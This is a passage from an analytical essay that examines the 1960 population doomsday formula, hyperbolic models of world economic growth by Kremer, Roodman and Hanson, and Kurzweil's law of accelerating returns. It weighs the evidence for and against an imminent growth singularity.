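Von Foerster and his students were confident about the date because they were extending two millennia of data by "only 4 percent". They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought their own forecast was accurate to within about ten years.

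The 4 per cent is a share of calendar time, which is a misleading measure for this kind of curve. The formula's population doubles slightly less than five times between year 0 and 1958, then infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" plotted population against the years left, with both on logarithmic scales, much as Stine did with speed a year later. On such a chart the fitted curve is a straight line, and doomsday is infinitely far along the time axis.

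The claim about the monarchs holds only if population followed the same curve all along. Yakovenko refitted the record with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth before 1700 followed a much slower curve, which would reach infinity in 3130. On these figures, Elizabeth I's forecast would have been about 1,100 years too late. The curve that reaches infinity in 2030 fits only from 1700 to 2000, so the 2026 date depends much more on growth since 1700 than on the seventeen centuries before. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

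No one in 1960 could have concluded from any of this that growth was about to slow. The errors were small, and the growth rate would soon rise above the formula's value.

### Right about the total, wrong about the growth

The table compares the formula with what happened. The actual figures are rounded from United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth by the formula | Actual annual growth |
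|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 0.9% |

For decades the formula looked remarkably successful. It beat most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), a news report based on an article in *The Independent*. Its forecast for 2000, forty years ahead, was only about 11 per cent too high, but its forecast for 2020 was more than three times the actual population.

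Writers disagree about when the formula failed, mainly because they look at different columns. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), puts the break around 1993, when the total population began to fall behind the formula. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the actual population was still above the formula's curve in 1994. These findings are compatible to within a year or so, and calculating from the formula puts the crossing at about 1994 or 1995.

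The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that it peaked in the 1960s, just after the forecast appeared. By the mid-1970s it had dropped below the formula's rate, which kept climbing. But fast growth in the 1960s had put the population more than 10 per cent above the curve, and the curve took about twenty years to catch up.

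During those years several people checked the forecast and found it on track. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner recalculated the date in 1975 and again got 2026, according to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018). In 1987 the cybernetics scholar Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The total was indeed ahead of the forecast, but for about a decade the population had been growing more slowly than the formula predicted.

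The doubling times also show the change. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) dates the first billion people to 1805, the second to 1926, the fourth to 1974 and the eighth to 2022. On a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling from one to two billion took 121 years and the next took 48, which is even faster than that. The following one should then have taken about 24 years and ended before 2000, but it took another 48. Exponential growth produces equal doubling times, but the growth rate fell during the second 48-year doubling, so population is now growing more slowly than an exponential.

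### Why births fell

The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. In the middle of the twentieth century, medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut deaths quickly while births stayed high, so population growth sped up. This is roughly what the 1960 model describes, since people were cooperating to keep each other alive. But deaths can't fall below zero, so lower mortality can raise the growth rate only so far. By Hart's figures, there were 32 births per 1,000 people in 1960. Even if nobody had died, that birth rate would have produced growth of only 3.2 per cent a year, and the formula's growth rate passed this figure in 1996. Matching the formula's rate for 2020, even with no deaths, would have required every woman of childbearing age to give birth more than once every two years.

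Birth rates fell instead. The world now has about 16 births a year per 1,000 people, half as many as in 1960, and women have 2.2 children on average, down from five. Lower child mortality, schooling for girls, city life and contraception all contributed. Coercion also contributed in some places, most notably under China's one-child policy.

In 1960 there was already evidence that population growth might slow, but it was in data for individual countries, not in world totals. French birth rates had been falling since the late eighteenth century, and by the 1930s couples in several Western European countries were having too few children to replace themselves. The baby boom after the Second World War obscured this trend, but by 1945 demographers had already described a general pattern in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow. Von Foerster and his students used world totals to smooth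 out local fluctuations and migration, but this also hid the countries where growth had already slowed.

A reader in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, was among the first to see the weak point. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found her letter in von Foerster's papers. She wrote to him in November 1960 after reading about the forecast in *Time*. She was middle-aged and pregnant, with two teenage daughters. If women could have only the children they wanted, she argued, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". She described other women who had no way to prevent or end a pregnancy, including one who had spent her last pregnancy in a wheelchair, had begged for sterilisation and was pregnant again. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said.

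She argues that the model assumes parents will want more children whenever society can feed them. More people may well produce more knowledge, and more knowledge may let a society feed more children, but once people could choose how many to have, better living conditions no longer led to faster population growth. Later economic models built on the same feedback also have to account for this change.

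### A failed forecast or a warning?

In 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall assessed the forecast in *Science* under the title "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) links to Birchenall's article and treats the forecast as a model that tracked a trend well until the conditions behind it changed. According to TechSpot, the link between population size and growth began to weaken in the mid-1960s. Adding United Nations data up to 2023 also weakens the link across the whole historical record, because the few added years contain the largest populations ever and so count heavily in the statistics. TechSpot cautions that the earliest figures rest on sparse archaeological evidence and on assumptions about technology, land use and population density. A smooth curve through such figures partly reflects those assumptions.

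Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who had discussed the model with von Foerster, objects in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that Birchenall mistook a tongue-in-cheek warning for a prediction. By Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system like the human population, and that humanity should curb its growth before the planet's limits forced it to. Rocha thinks von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to produce a "people-stat", a control that holds population steady as a thermostat holds temperature.

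The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had over the previous two thousand years. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, but the closing pages are largely about how to reduce births. They argue for a "peoplo-stat" to control population, which would require about half as many births, or slightly more than two children per family. The proposals mentioned include laws and heavy taxes on larger families, as well as emigration into space, on the regrettable condition that no one who left could be allowed back.

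Rocha's claim that von Foerster *expected* a control is harder to support from the text. The paper calls such a mechanism extraordinarily difficult to establish and urges people to create one rather than wait for outside forces. Von Foerster also defended the forecast in *Science* without saying that he was joking. MacEachern reports that von Foerster once wrote a withering reply to a letter that turned out to be a joke, and had to revise his reply in a hurry before it went to press. MacEachern thinks the archive doesn't settle what von Foerster intended.

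If the paper was a warning, there is little sign that it caused the fall in births. It reached a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 and a US Supreme Court case on abortion in 1971, according to the news report based on *The Independent*. But population growth peaked within a few years of publication, and births fell in many countries where hardly anyone can have heard of the paper. The world reached the birth rate the paper called for without building the peoplo-stat it proposed.

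On either reading, the forecast only weakly supports the idea that a steepening curve makes a transition nearly inevitable. On Birchenall's reading, the cause of the acceleration stopped working, so the argument's second premise failed. On Rocha's, the forecasters never held the fourth premise, that nobody would stop the process, and hoped it was false.

The formula predicted total population quite well for more than thirty years, so Rocha goes too far in drawing the general lesson that past data will fail to predict complex systems that adapt and regulate themselves. But extending a curve is risky even when the forecaster knows about the slowdown. Yakovenko added a bend to the hyperbola, got a good fit from 1700 to 2023 and predicted that population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. By United Nations counts, it has already reached about 8.3 billion and is still growing. The World Bank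 counts that Yakovenko used run slightly lower, but at the current pace they should also pass 8.23 billion at about this time. Demographers, who work from births and deaths at each age instead of fitting a curve to the total, expect a peak of about 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

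## Has the world economy followed a curve that goes vertical?

Population growth began to slow in the 1960s, but the world economy kept growing fast. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for Open Philanthropy, puts world output in 2019 at $74 trillion in 1990 prices, twice the figure for 2000. A defender of the steepening curve can therefore use output instead of population. The choice makes little difference before about 1800, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence and output grew only about as fast as population.

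Economists also have a theory of why the curve should steepen. It explains how people who cooperate multiply faster as their numbers grow, which the 1960 population formula assumed without explanation.

### More people, more ideas, more food

The best-known version is in Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Two farmers can't use the same plough in different fields at once, but both can use the idea of a plough. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use what they invent.

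Let N be population and A the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = AN^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. Each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before, so income per head, AN^(α−1), falls as population rises. Kremer then adopts the view of Thomas Malthus that population grows when income is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. If population adjusts at once, income always equals ȳ, and

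N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

Kremer's generous estimate of land's share of output, 1 − α, is a third. With that share, population rises with the cube of technology, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people at the same income per person.

The last step concerns ideas. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, the growth rate of technology is gN, where g stands for research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

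(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1−α).

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, so the growth exponent is 2. The curve is almost exactly the one von Foerster and his students fitted in 1960.

The result doesn't depend much on the details. Even if each invention adds only a fixed amount to technology, instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate of population is proportional to N^α, or roughly N^(2/3), and the curve still goes vertical.

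Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model predicts. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar results. But many things rose together over this period, so the correlation can't show that more people caused faster progress.

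A natural experiment gives better evidence. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several regions of the world. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people, and the model predicts they would develop faster. Kremer compared them around 1500, when European voyages were restoring contact.

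| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farms, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither tool and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculates that chance alone would put the four inhabited regions in this order one time in 24.

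That calculation assumes that land area is unrelated to any other cause of progress. But a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals that people might domesticate, and this alone could have put the Old World ahead. The model also predicts the ranking better than the actual densities. When Kremer adjusted it to match the density of the Old World, it predicted less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. That fit also required population to drive growth about six times as strongly as in the worldwide data. The experiment is good evidence that isolated small groups fall behind, but weak evidence for the exact formula.

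### A fitted exponent and a date

Roodman applied the same idea to output. The series starts in 10,000 BC with four million people on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all, and ends in 2019. The technical paper behind the essay, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), models growth roughly as

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks,

where s, B and δ are constants and δ mostly represents wear and loss. The growth exponent p is 1 + B, so any B above zero makes the curve capable of reaching infinity.

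Earlier researchers usually fitted a smooth curve and treated each data point's distance from it as error. Roodman objects that a shock such as the Black Death changes the size of the economy from which all later growth starts, so its effects build up over time. Roodman's model therefore adds a small random disturbance at every instant and calculates the range of histories that could follow. This method can also handle very unevenly spaced data, in which the first two points are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. Roodman also hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy possible rather than certain.

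The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. Starting from the 2019 level of output, the median date at which output becomes infinite in the model is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 2031 to 2063. The chance in the model that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

Taken at face value, that figure would make the transition almost certain. But it assumes the equation is right, and Roodman notes that the calculations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. Other results suggest that this uncertainty is large. When Roodman fitted the equation to a series starting a million years ago, the estimated chance that an economy of that time would never explode was 98 per cent. When he fitted it to income per head, the median path reached infinity before 6600 BC.

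The research group AI Impacts separately estimates a similar exponent, between 1.5 and 1.75. Its *Historical economic growth trends* also shows how much the predicted date depends on the period used. A curve extrapolated from growth between the years 0 and 500 reaches infinity sometime between 1700 and 2000, while one based on growth between 500 and 1000 does so in about 2100.

Roodman's curve fits recent growth badly. A curve with B = 0.55 that becomes vertical in 2047 should already have been growing by 6 or 7 per cent a year in 2019, but actual growth between 2000 and 2019 averaged less than 4 per cent. To check whether such misses are just noise, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each date and compared the next observation with the range of predictions. Output was above the 90th percentile of that range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and every observation since 1990 has been low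 in the range.

The time world output takes to double also shrank until about 1975 and then stopped shrinking. According to the figures in Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, successive doublings since the year 0 took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. With Roodman's exponent, each doubling should take about two-thirds as long as the one before, so all the remaining doublings would have fitted into the 32 years after 1975. Instead, the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was no faster.

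As a result, the predicted date keeps moving later. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2031 when fitted to data up to 2000, and 2047 when fitted to data up to 2019, so 19 more years of data moved the date 16 years later. If growth continues at its present pace, the model will always predict infinite output within a few decades.

### A few eras with abrupt changes between them

Steady growth since the 1960s is less puzzling if history consists of a few long periods of exponential growth. The economist Robin Hanson developed this view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), using estimates of world output back to two million BC. His preferred model has three eras.

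| Era | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The world economy has never doubled in six years, the time given in the last row. In Hanson's formula, one era gives way to the next gradually, and the fit suggests that farming displaced hunting quickly, while industry has built on the older economy and is taking over slowly. At the midpoint of this transition, which the model puts in 2020, the overall growth rate is the average of the two eras' rates, so output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years, but the latest doubling took 19. Hanson's curve therefore also predicted growth that was too fast, though it missed by less than the hyperbola he fitted for comparison, which reached infinity in 2004.

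His model fitted the data better than that hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7 per cent against 10 per cent, but it also has more adjustable numbers, which always helps a fit. The number of eras is also uncertain. A variant that adds exponentials together needs an extra era with a doubling time of 58 years, and Hanson struggles to say what that era was.

If the next change of era resembles the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of one or two hundred, and the economy would double about every two weeks. The abstract of a later version gives a doubling time of days, while Hanson's blog post *Testing My Growth Model* gives a month or less. The timing of the change is much vaguer. Hanson gets dates from 1976 to 2120, depending on what he assumes successive eras have in common.

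The two accounts predict very different growth in the years before the next transition. On Roodman's curve, annual growth would keep rising, to about 9 per cent 20 years before the asymptote, 18 per cent ten years before and 36 per cent five years before. People would have decades of warning, and a long period without acceleration would count against the prediction.

On Hanson's account, growth could stay at 3 or 4 per cent a year until shortly before a new era of much faster growth. In one illustration, the new era first becomes noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate rises by 6 per cent of its previous value, for example from 4 per cent to 4.24. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. It then settles into a new constant doubling time, and its size never becomes infinite. Decades of steady growth are consistent with this account, which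 predicts them, so they are not evidence against a coming transition.

Total output would then be a poor place to look for early signs. Hanson suggests looking for a small part of the economy that already grows at the new pace. From about 1750 the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, while world output took about a century to double. But many small sectors grow quickly for a time, and almost all of them slow down as the size of the wider economy limits them.

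Hanson bases his forecast on only two changes of era, and he has no theory that requires another. He suggests that a faster way of growing may become possible once the economy reaches a certain size, but he says his forecast depends on such a way existing. His account is a reason to take a sudden transition seriously, but it can't show that one is nearly inevitable.

### Is the acceleration a single event?

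Both accounts depend on the same figures for the premodern economy. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that these figures are too poor to support claims about the shape of growth before modern times. The acceleration might then have been a single event, the Industrial Revolution, preceded by a poorly understood mix of growth and stagnation.

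The complaint about data is well supported. One indicator Roodman uses puts the uncertainty in world population at 25 per cent in 1700, 75 per cent in the year 1 and 100 per cent in 10,000 BC. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates both Kremer and Roodman rely on, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Income figures are weaker still. Roodman had to assume that income per head rose in step with population between a few benchmark years before 1500.

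Kremer's strict proportionality also fails on his own population figures, which rise from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1. A curve with a growth exponent of 2 that passes through both points reaches infinity around AD 240, but population barely tripled between the year 1 and 1600.

Roodman replies to Garfinkel that this matters less than it seems. An exponent of 2 may be wrong, but any exponent above 1 still makes the curve go vertical, and his own estimate is about 1.55. He also tested whether errors in the old figures drive the result. Multiplying or dividing the earliest ones by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. This suggests that errors in the general level of the ancient estimates matter little. The test is weaker evidence about errors in their shape, because it shifts them all in the same direction and leaves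 the gradual rise in place.

Kremer's rough figures are enough to show that population growth accelerated before industry. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent a year from then until 1600. The first increase is far too large to be explained by errors in the data, and it coincides with the invention of farming. The second is a doubling over many centuries, which is much weaker evidence of continuous acceleration. Industry also can't explain the results of the comparison of isolated regions, which ends around 1500.

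So there were probably at least two accelerations, but it is unclear whether growth rose smoothly between them. A commenter in the same discussion who leans towards the smooth view accepts that the data can't show whether growth was picking up much before the Industrial Revolution. He favors the smooth curve because it is simpler. A theory with three eras has more parameters, so any particular version of it should start with a lower probability. Garfinkel thinks that if growth wasn't hyperbolic, each era was most likely messy, with a rough upper limit on how fast an economy could grow.

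Roodman concedes that growth may well have come in episodes and that those episodes may all be over. But he doubts that this should make anyone more confident of a calm future. Extrapolating from Hanson's episodes gives a forecast of even more abrupt change than extending the hyperbola does.

That is a fair reply to someone who puts the chance of another acceleration near zero. But it doesn't support the claim that a transition is nearly certain by 2047 or any other date. That claim depends on a regular curve, and Garfinkel objects that nobody can establish one.

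### How the loop opened

In Kremer's theory, more output leads to more people, more people to more ideas, and more ideas to more output. Births have fallen worldwide since the 1960s, so more output no longer leads to more people.

Kremer's model allows for this. The simple version assumes that population adjusts immediately to new technology, which is reasonable when technology improves slowly. But population can only grow so fast, while the growth rate of technology keeps rising with the number of people. Eventually technology improves faster than population can keep up, and income per person starts to rise. Birth rates have tended to fall at high incomes, because parents' time becomes more valuable and they invest more in each child's education, so population growth slows. The feedback that produced the hyperbola therefore also ends it, and the full model doesn't predict infinity in 2026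 or any other year.

What happens next depends on how hard new ideas are to find. A widely used equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 has the form

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity (a different δ from Roodman's). The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The growth rate of technology is then δL^λ/A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which happens when technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of L. Steady progress therefore needs an ever larger number of researchers. With a constant number, as Ord points out, the equation doesn't allow even exponential growth.

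Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth, uses this to reconcile the ancient and modern records in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. Models of this kind give super-exponential growth for the period when more output led to more people. After that link ended, they give roughly exponential growth at best, and only while the population keeps growing. On this view, it is unsurprising that growth in the richest economies hasn't accelerated since about 1880.

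The US record fits this explanation poorly. By Roodman's figures, American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet income per head kept growing at about 1.7 per cent. If progress depended only on population growth, it should have slowed a great deal. Part of the reason it didn't is that the number of researchers can grow faster than the population, as more people go to university and countries such as China join the search for new ideas. That can make up for slower population growth for a long time, but the share of people who do research can't rise forever.

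A shrinking population would be worse, and Jones has studied this case too. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, that technology now improves by 1 per cent a year, and that the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year for ever. All future research then adds up to only 100 years of work at today's level, and technology rises towards twice its present level but never passes it. In this equation, any permanent exponential decline in researchers puts a ceiling on technology, though how high the ceiling is depends on the numbers. Since demographers expect world population to peak this century, the default outcome of the theory behind the steepening curve is now eventual stagnation.

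Roodman's theoretical model has a different outcome because it lets the economy reinvest output in every factor of production, including technology. In most standard growth models, labour and technology grow at fixed rates that nothing in the economy can change, and Roodman objects that such models produce steady growth only because their builders assumed it. In a simple example of Roodman's model, the economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. When all four double, output quadruples, because twice the labour, capital and skills are also used twice as efficiently. The larger output allows larger investments, so the four factors triple in the next round and output rises ninefold, to 36.

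In his more detailed version, growth still explodes even when improving technology holds down births. This is because the model turns output directly into technology, as if a laboratory budget could produce discoveries regardless of the number of scientists. In practice, most research money has gone to paying people. World output and research spending have risen enormously since the 1960s without making the economy grow faster, which suggests that the supply of capable people has limited progress.

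The feedback loop would return if an economy could buy workers as it buys machines, at a constant cost in output. Doubling both workers and machines would double output, so if the economy reinvested a fixed share of its output, their numbers would have a growth rate proportional to A. Better technology would raise that growth rate, and the growing workforce would find further improvements. If we ignore wear and tear and combine this with Jones's equation, dA/dt ends up proportional to A², which produces a vertical asymptote. This holds for any positive λ and β, so making ideas harder to find delays the asymptote but doesn't prevent it.

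Scarce natural resources would weaken this result. Roodman found that a fixed stock of them, with a tenth share in production, wouldn't stabilise the economy unless ideas got harder to find far more steeply than US data from 1930 to 2015 suggest. But when he let economic activity use up the stock, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

For most of history, people turned output into labour by feeding children, who took about 15 or 20 years to become workers. If AI could do the work of researchers, a company could buy more labour as fast as it could obtain the chips and electricity.

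## If every technology levels off, can technology as a whole keep accelerating?

Technology, which the economic models above treat as a single quantity, consists of many separate techniques, each of which sooner or later stops improving much. Anyone who expects progress as a whole to accelerate has to explain how it can do so when every technique levels off. The best-known explanation is Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which he introduced in 1999 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and has defended ever since.

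### One S-curve after another

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) divides the history of technology into paradigms, which are basic approaches to a task, such as making computers faster by shrinking their transistors. Each paradigm follows an S-curve and slows as it nears its limits. Kurzweil argues that a new paradigm then takes over, which engineers build with the tools the old one gave them. The envelope of these curves, a line along their tops, keeps rising even though each curve levels off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls the result "a cascade of S-curves".

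If each technology improves a thousandfold over 20 years and then stops, and the next one starts where it stopped, performance doubles about every two years for as long as successors keep coming. If each successor instead makes the same improvement in half the time of the one before, the overall performance curve becomes vertical after 40 years. If a successor arrives 50 years late, performance plateaus for 50 years. S-curves are compatible with all three outcomes, so the long-run trend depends on when successors arrive and how much they improve performance.

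Kurzweil's main evidence comes from computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. They used five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. In *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a collection of his essays, he describes how engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller without losing the vacuum. Transistors, which need no vacuum, then took over. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, so the trend in computing power per dollar began before Moore's law, and Kurzweil expects it to continue after Moore's law ends.

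### A growth rate that keeps growing

Kurzweil estimates that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. That is faster than exponential growth, and he offers two models to explain it.

In the first, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The computing power that a dollar buys, V, is proportional to W. Better computers help people add to this knowledge. If dW/dt is proportional to V, both quantities grow exponentially. But as computers become cheaper, people spend more on them. If total spending N grows exponentially and dW/dt is proportional to NV, then the growth rate of W is proportional to N. That rate therefore rises exponentially, and W grows doubly exponentially.

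The second model appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, and doesn't involve spending. Leaving out a minor term, it is

dA/dt = kA log A.

The growth rate here is proportional to log A, so it doubles only when A is squared. Kurzweil justifies the logarithm as a network effect. He thinks each member's benefit from a network rises only with the logarithm of the network's size.

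Kurzweil knew that a slightly stronger feedback, dA/dt = kA^p with p above 1, makes A infinite in a finite time. He rejected it because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" when matter and energy seem finite, and because a double exponential matched the trends. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the same kinds of equation in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, and was surprised that setting the exponent to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a time when change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow, and he has repeatedly said that growth rates will stay finite.

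He also fitted a double exponential to the twentieth-century data. It gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 0.9 years |

The last row was a forecast, and it turned out too high. In a 2024 Science Friday interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil put the latest figure at 135 billion calculations per second for one dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000, which is about a 74th of the forecast. *Halfway to the Singularity* also finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude in Kurzweil's own data. But he had assumed in 2001 that future computers would mostly do the simpler arithmetic of neural networks, at a hundredth of the cost or less, and chips built for such arithmetic come closer to the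 forecast.

The shape of the curve is a more serious problem. Kurzweil writes in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. That is one doubling about every 16 months, while his figures for 1939 to 2005 imply one about every 20 months. Growth did speed up a little, but the formula predicted a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the trend is an "absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", so he now describes an ordinary exponential, without the rising growth rate he reported in 2001.

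A blog post, *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, disputes that growth has been slower than Kurzweil forecast. It adds a graphics card to his old chart and argues that the trend continued essentially unabated from 1900 to 2023, contrary to analyses that find doubling times of two or three years. In one such analysis, *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that calculations per dollar on graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years. The disagreement comes partly from what each side compares. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu followed one type of chip, while Kurzweil's series moves from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and then to AI chips. His series therefore includes the gains from switching, which is how the overall trend can rise faster than the trend for any single type of chip.

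### Successors that came and successors that didn't

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that a new paradigm had already taken over at least four times in computing. Four successes and no failures are encouraging, but the sample is small. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance of a fifth success at five in six. That estimate is generous, because Kurzweil chose computing after seeing that new paradigms had kept arriving there.

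The blog post *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* discusses the common criticism that Kurzweil picked favourable cases and left out technologies that violate his law. One response there is that the criticism is much less useful without specific examples.

Clock speed is an example from computing. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran at 0.74 million cycles per second, and its fastest chips in 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, about 5,000 times as fast. Twenty years later the fastest ran at about 6 billion. Chips had become so hot that engineers could no longer raise the clock speed much, so they put several processors on each chip instead. Calculations per dollar continued to rise, which helped with tasks that several processors can share, but much less with tasks in which each step has to wait for the previous one. Whether a successor arrived therefore depends on which measure of performance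 is used. In 2001 Kurzweil had attributed half of the gain from smaller transistors to rising speed, since twice as many fitted on a chip and each ran twice as fast.

A new paradigm can work and still fail if it doesn't attract enough buyers, as happened in aviation. Jets replaced propellers on long routes, and from 1976 Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of other jets. But it was expensive to run, and its sonic boom restricted where it could fly. Airlines retired it in 2003, and today's airliners fly about as fast as the jets of the late 1950s.

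Kurzweil was also partly wrong about what would come next in computing. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but leading processors are still made of silicon, and much of the recent gain has come from graphics and AI chips that do many calculations at once. One could call these chips a sixth paradigm or a better use of the fifth. But if every important improvement counts as a new paradigm, no evidence could show that a successor had failed to arrive.

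He expects successors because the resources behind technological evolution are "relatively unbounded". Each stage provides better tools for the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options. He thinks computing won't approach the limits set by matter and energy in this century. But a distant limit doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a practical way to approach it. Physics allows spacecraft far faster than any people have built, as Stine's speed curve showed.

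Fisher and Severini describe Kurzweil's law as the most ambitious attempt to show that a technological transformation is inevitable rather than likely. They point out that Kurzweil extends the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a universe full of intelligence. This widens the law's scope but adds no evidence that a particular technology will have a successor in time.

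### Milestones that crowd towards the present

For the longer record, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) relies on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events in biological and technological evolution by how long ago they happened and how long passed before the next one. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic.

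The obvious objection is that people remember recent events better and divide them more finely. If you asked someone for the most memorable events of their life, they might name three from the past ten weeks, three from the rest of the past two years, and three from the rest of the past two decades. On Kurzweil's axes these events would also form a roughly straight line, as if life were accelerating towards today. Any list with about the same number of events for each tenfold increase in age would produce such a line.

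The choice of events on the chart raises the same suspicion. The chart counts the emergence of mammals as one event but lists the computer and the personal computer separately. Dividing the evolution of mammals as finely would add many more milestones to the distant past and shrink the gaps there.

Kurzweil anticipated the complaint about selection and combined 15 lists of milestones, including ones based on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and material from the American Museum of Natural History. Combining lists evens out the quirks of individual authors, but it can't remove a bias they all share, such as their modern point of view. Still, bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Early humans made similar stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years, and no way of counting milestones would make that period look as eventful as the twentieth century.

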